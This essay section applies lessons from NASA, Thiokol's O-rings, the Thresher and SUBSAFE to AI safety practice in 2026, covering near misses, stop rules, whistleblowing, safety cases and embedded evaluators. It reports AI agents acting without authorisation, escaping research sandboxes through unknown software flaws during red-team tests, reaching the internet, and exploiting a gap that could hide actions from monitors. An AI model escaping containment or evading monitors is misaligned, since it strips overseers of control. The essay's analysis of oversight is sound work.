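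### Getting people to see a near miss

Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on lucky escapes led them and other researchers to look for ways to correct the mistake. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* used NASA's reports of anomalies on uncrewed missions, which covered 1989 to 2010 according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). Staff reported more near misses when NASA put more emphasis on safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and when more was at stake in a project. Each factor had its own effect, and the two together had an additional one.

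More reports can mean that people are noticing more problems or that equipment is getting worse, and records like these can't fully separate the two. The researchers therefore ran laboratory experiments, which confirmed that each factor helped people distinguish a near miss from a success. In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) tested subtler cues in three studies. Messages that suggested accountability, the importance of the project or caution about risk made business students examine near misses more critically. They also worked on NASA managers and contractors, who had far more experience of real projects.

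This remedy is inexpensive and has the best experimental evidence of any. But the experiments measured how people judged events, not whether their organisations had fewer accidents. A message may also lose its effect when staff see it every day or when their managers contradict it. Peter Madsen, one of the researchers, told BYU News that employees are very good at picking up what their managers really value.

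Staff also need an easy way to report what they notice. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) recommends anonymous reports, no blame, short forms and a direct channel to commanding officers. CNA warns that the culture this requires may take years to develop.

AI developers have many incidents to learn from. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If OpenAI had treated near misses as failures in June, it would have counted the alert about agents on its own network as a failed test of its isolation, whether or not the agents had done any damage.

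### Stop rules and protected objections

With a stop rule, people agree in advance which results will halt the work. Without one, people under pressure can review a bad number and find reasons to accept it. The Thresher's shipyard could have agreed to test every joint if more than 2 per cent of the sampled joints were bad. Since 14 per cent were bad, that rule would have required testing them all. Instead, the shipyard tested joints only where this did not delay the ship, which was close to the opposite of a stop rule.

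Agreeing on the rule early also answers Mulloy's complaint about the O-rings, that engineers were inventing a temperature limit on the eve of a launch. But a stop rule can measure the wrong thing, and the people it binds can rewrite it. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. A stop rule is therefore much stronger if changing it requires the consent of someone outside management, and if changes cannot apply to a model already in testing.

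Somebody also has to be able to say that a rule is missing or that managers are ignoring one. Before a submarine goes to sea, the Navy's certifying official verifies that every office agrees, and also discusses any dissent. This demands more than asking people on a conference call whether anyone objects.

Formal protection for people who object is uneven among AI developers. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The policies were good on ways to submit reports but weak on handling them, and even the highest-scoring companies scored at or near zero on parts of the investigation process. Reviewers also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from disparaging the company.

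In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what the employees shared. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and a dismissal can have that effect even if it was justified. OpenAI could reduce that fear by stating exactly what staff may tell an evaluator without asking first.

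California's AI safety law bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks if they report a reasonable belief that there is a substantial danger of catastrophe or that the company has broken the law. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate. The law does not list outside evaluators. It also gives no employee the power to stop a release.

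### OpenAI's pauses and its call for safety cases

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in the late summer of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company announced a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face break-in and moved resources towards safety. In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error.

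During the 11-day pause in September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents moved between systems and reached the live internet using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

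This restart was much better than the one of 7 July, when OpenAI repaired a server without asking what the agents would try next. In September it tested directly what they would try. But the company also judged its own result. According to The Tribune, it reported finding no way online that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. That does not rule out routes that take more effort, and agents have shown that they will pursue those. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so nobody outside the company could have objected in time.

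On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI proposed a stricter procedure in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

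A safety case puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to proceed. Thiokol's engineers had to show that the joint would fail, whereas a safety case would have required managers to show why it would seal at that morning's temperature, and they had no data from a flight that cold. OpenAI's proposal extends safety cases from release to training, which matters because the July break-in happened before any release.

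OpenAI currently calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that AI models may be too unpredictable for the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This is a fair description of the science, but it also means that the company could resume training before it had a rule for what the documentation must prove.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that tests just before a release come too late, as Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, had argued in July. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as which uses are monitored. Apollo has an interest in this because it hopes to do such work.

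Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. One of Anthropic's criteria is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company.

Accenture is a weaker choice than METR by that standard. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two already run a business group together. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but a report that damaged Anthropic would still hurt Accenture's own sales.

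OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in late September. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI narrowed its pledge within about two months, although this first phase could still lead to fuller access.

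OpenAI set the questions and the period for METR's investigation of the July incident, so the investigators never examined why staff let the tests continue. METR nonetheless called the access it was given "an excellent precedent", as Forlini reports, and with reason, because few companies have let outsiders read the reasoning of a model that attacked someone. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

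That review is the clearest evidence so far that outsiders with good access find gaps the company has missed. It is less clear whether they can keep a company from accepting a gap. Anthropic describes their task as sharing evidence and reasoned conclusions, which is closer to the Navy's audits than to its technical authority. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. A company could prevent this by promising to send an evaluator's serious objections to the board and to hold the work until the board answers.

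Illinois will require audits from 2028, but auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan, so much depends on what the plan covers. OpenAI's framework for meeting AI laws covers models it has released and, only "in some cases", models in internal use. An audit based on a document like this could leave out some of the decisions made before a release.

### When checks become paperwork

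Formal checks can give false assurance. US Army officers certified training that never took place, and at NASA, completed forms gave people false comfort. Safety cases can fail in the same way. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had one when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise and had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, an assumption they were supposed to test.

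The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave a similar warning about the new audit laws. The danger grows with the number of checks, because people with too many forms to complete stop thinking about each one. This is a good argument for SUBSAFE's narrow scope. The Navy leaves fire, weapons and reactor safety to other programmes, so a SUBSAFE inspector has only one question to answer.

An organisation can tell whether a check still works from how often it stops anything. Suppose 5 per cent of the proposals that reach a review have a serious flaw and reviewers catch half of these. The chance that they would approve 200 proposals in a row is less than 1 per cent. If they do, either the proposals are unusually good or the review has become a formality. Managers can find out which by occasionally submitting a deliberately flawed proposal without telling the reviewers.

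### The safety cost of waiting

Delay can also lead to deaths or leave people at risk. A patient waiting for a drug may die before the trial ends. OpenAI argued that GPT-6 Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions than the model it replaced, so delaying its release would have kept customers on the worse model.

A rough calculation shows when this argument succeeds. Suppose the old model causes ten serious incidents a month and the developer expects the new one to cause five. Another month of testing would then mean five more incidents. If the new model might also have a hidden fault that would cause 500, the delay is worthwhile if the tests reduce the chance of releasing that fault by more than one percentage point. The answer depends on how much the tests are likely to find, so a developer should say what it intends to learn from a delay.

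The argument is much weaker for a training run or an internal test, because no customer is using a more dangerous product while they wait. A pause can still slow safety research or let a less careful competitor get ahead, but an 11-day pause is unlikely to do much of either.

People will also put off stopping if they think the only alternative to carrying on is a complete stop. After the Thresher sank, the Navy restricted how deep its submarines could dive until it understood what had happened, rather than keeping them in port. This let crews keep working while ruling out the most dangerous use. An AI developer could similarly remove a model's internet access or its ability to run code while staff investigate an alert. A measure that disrupts little work is easier to order at the first bad sign, when there is still little evidence.
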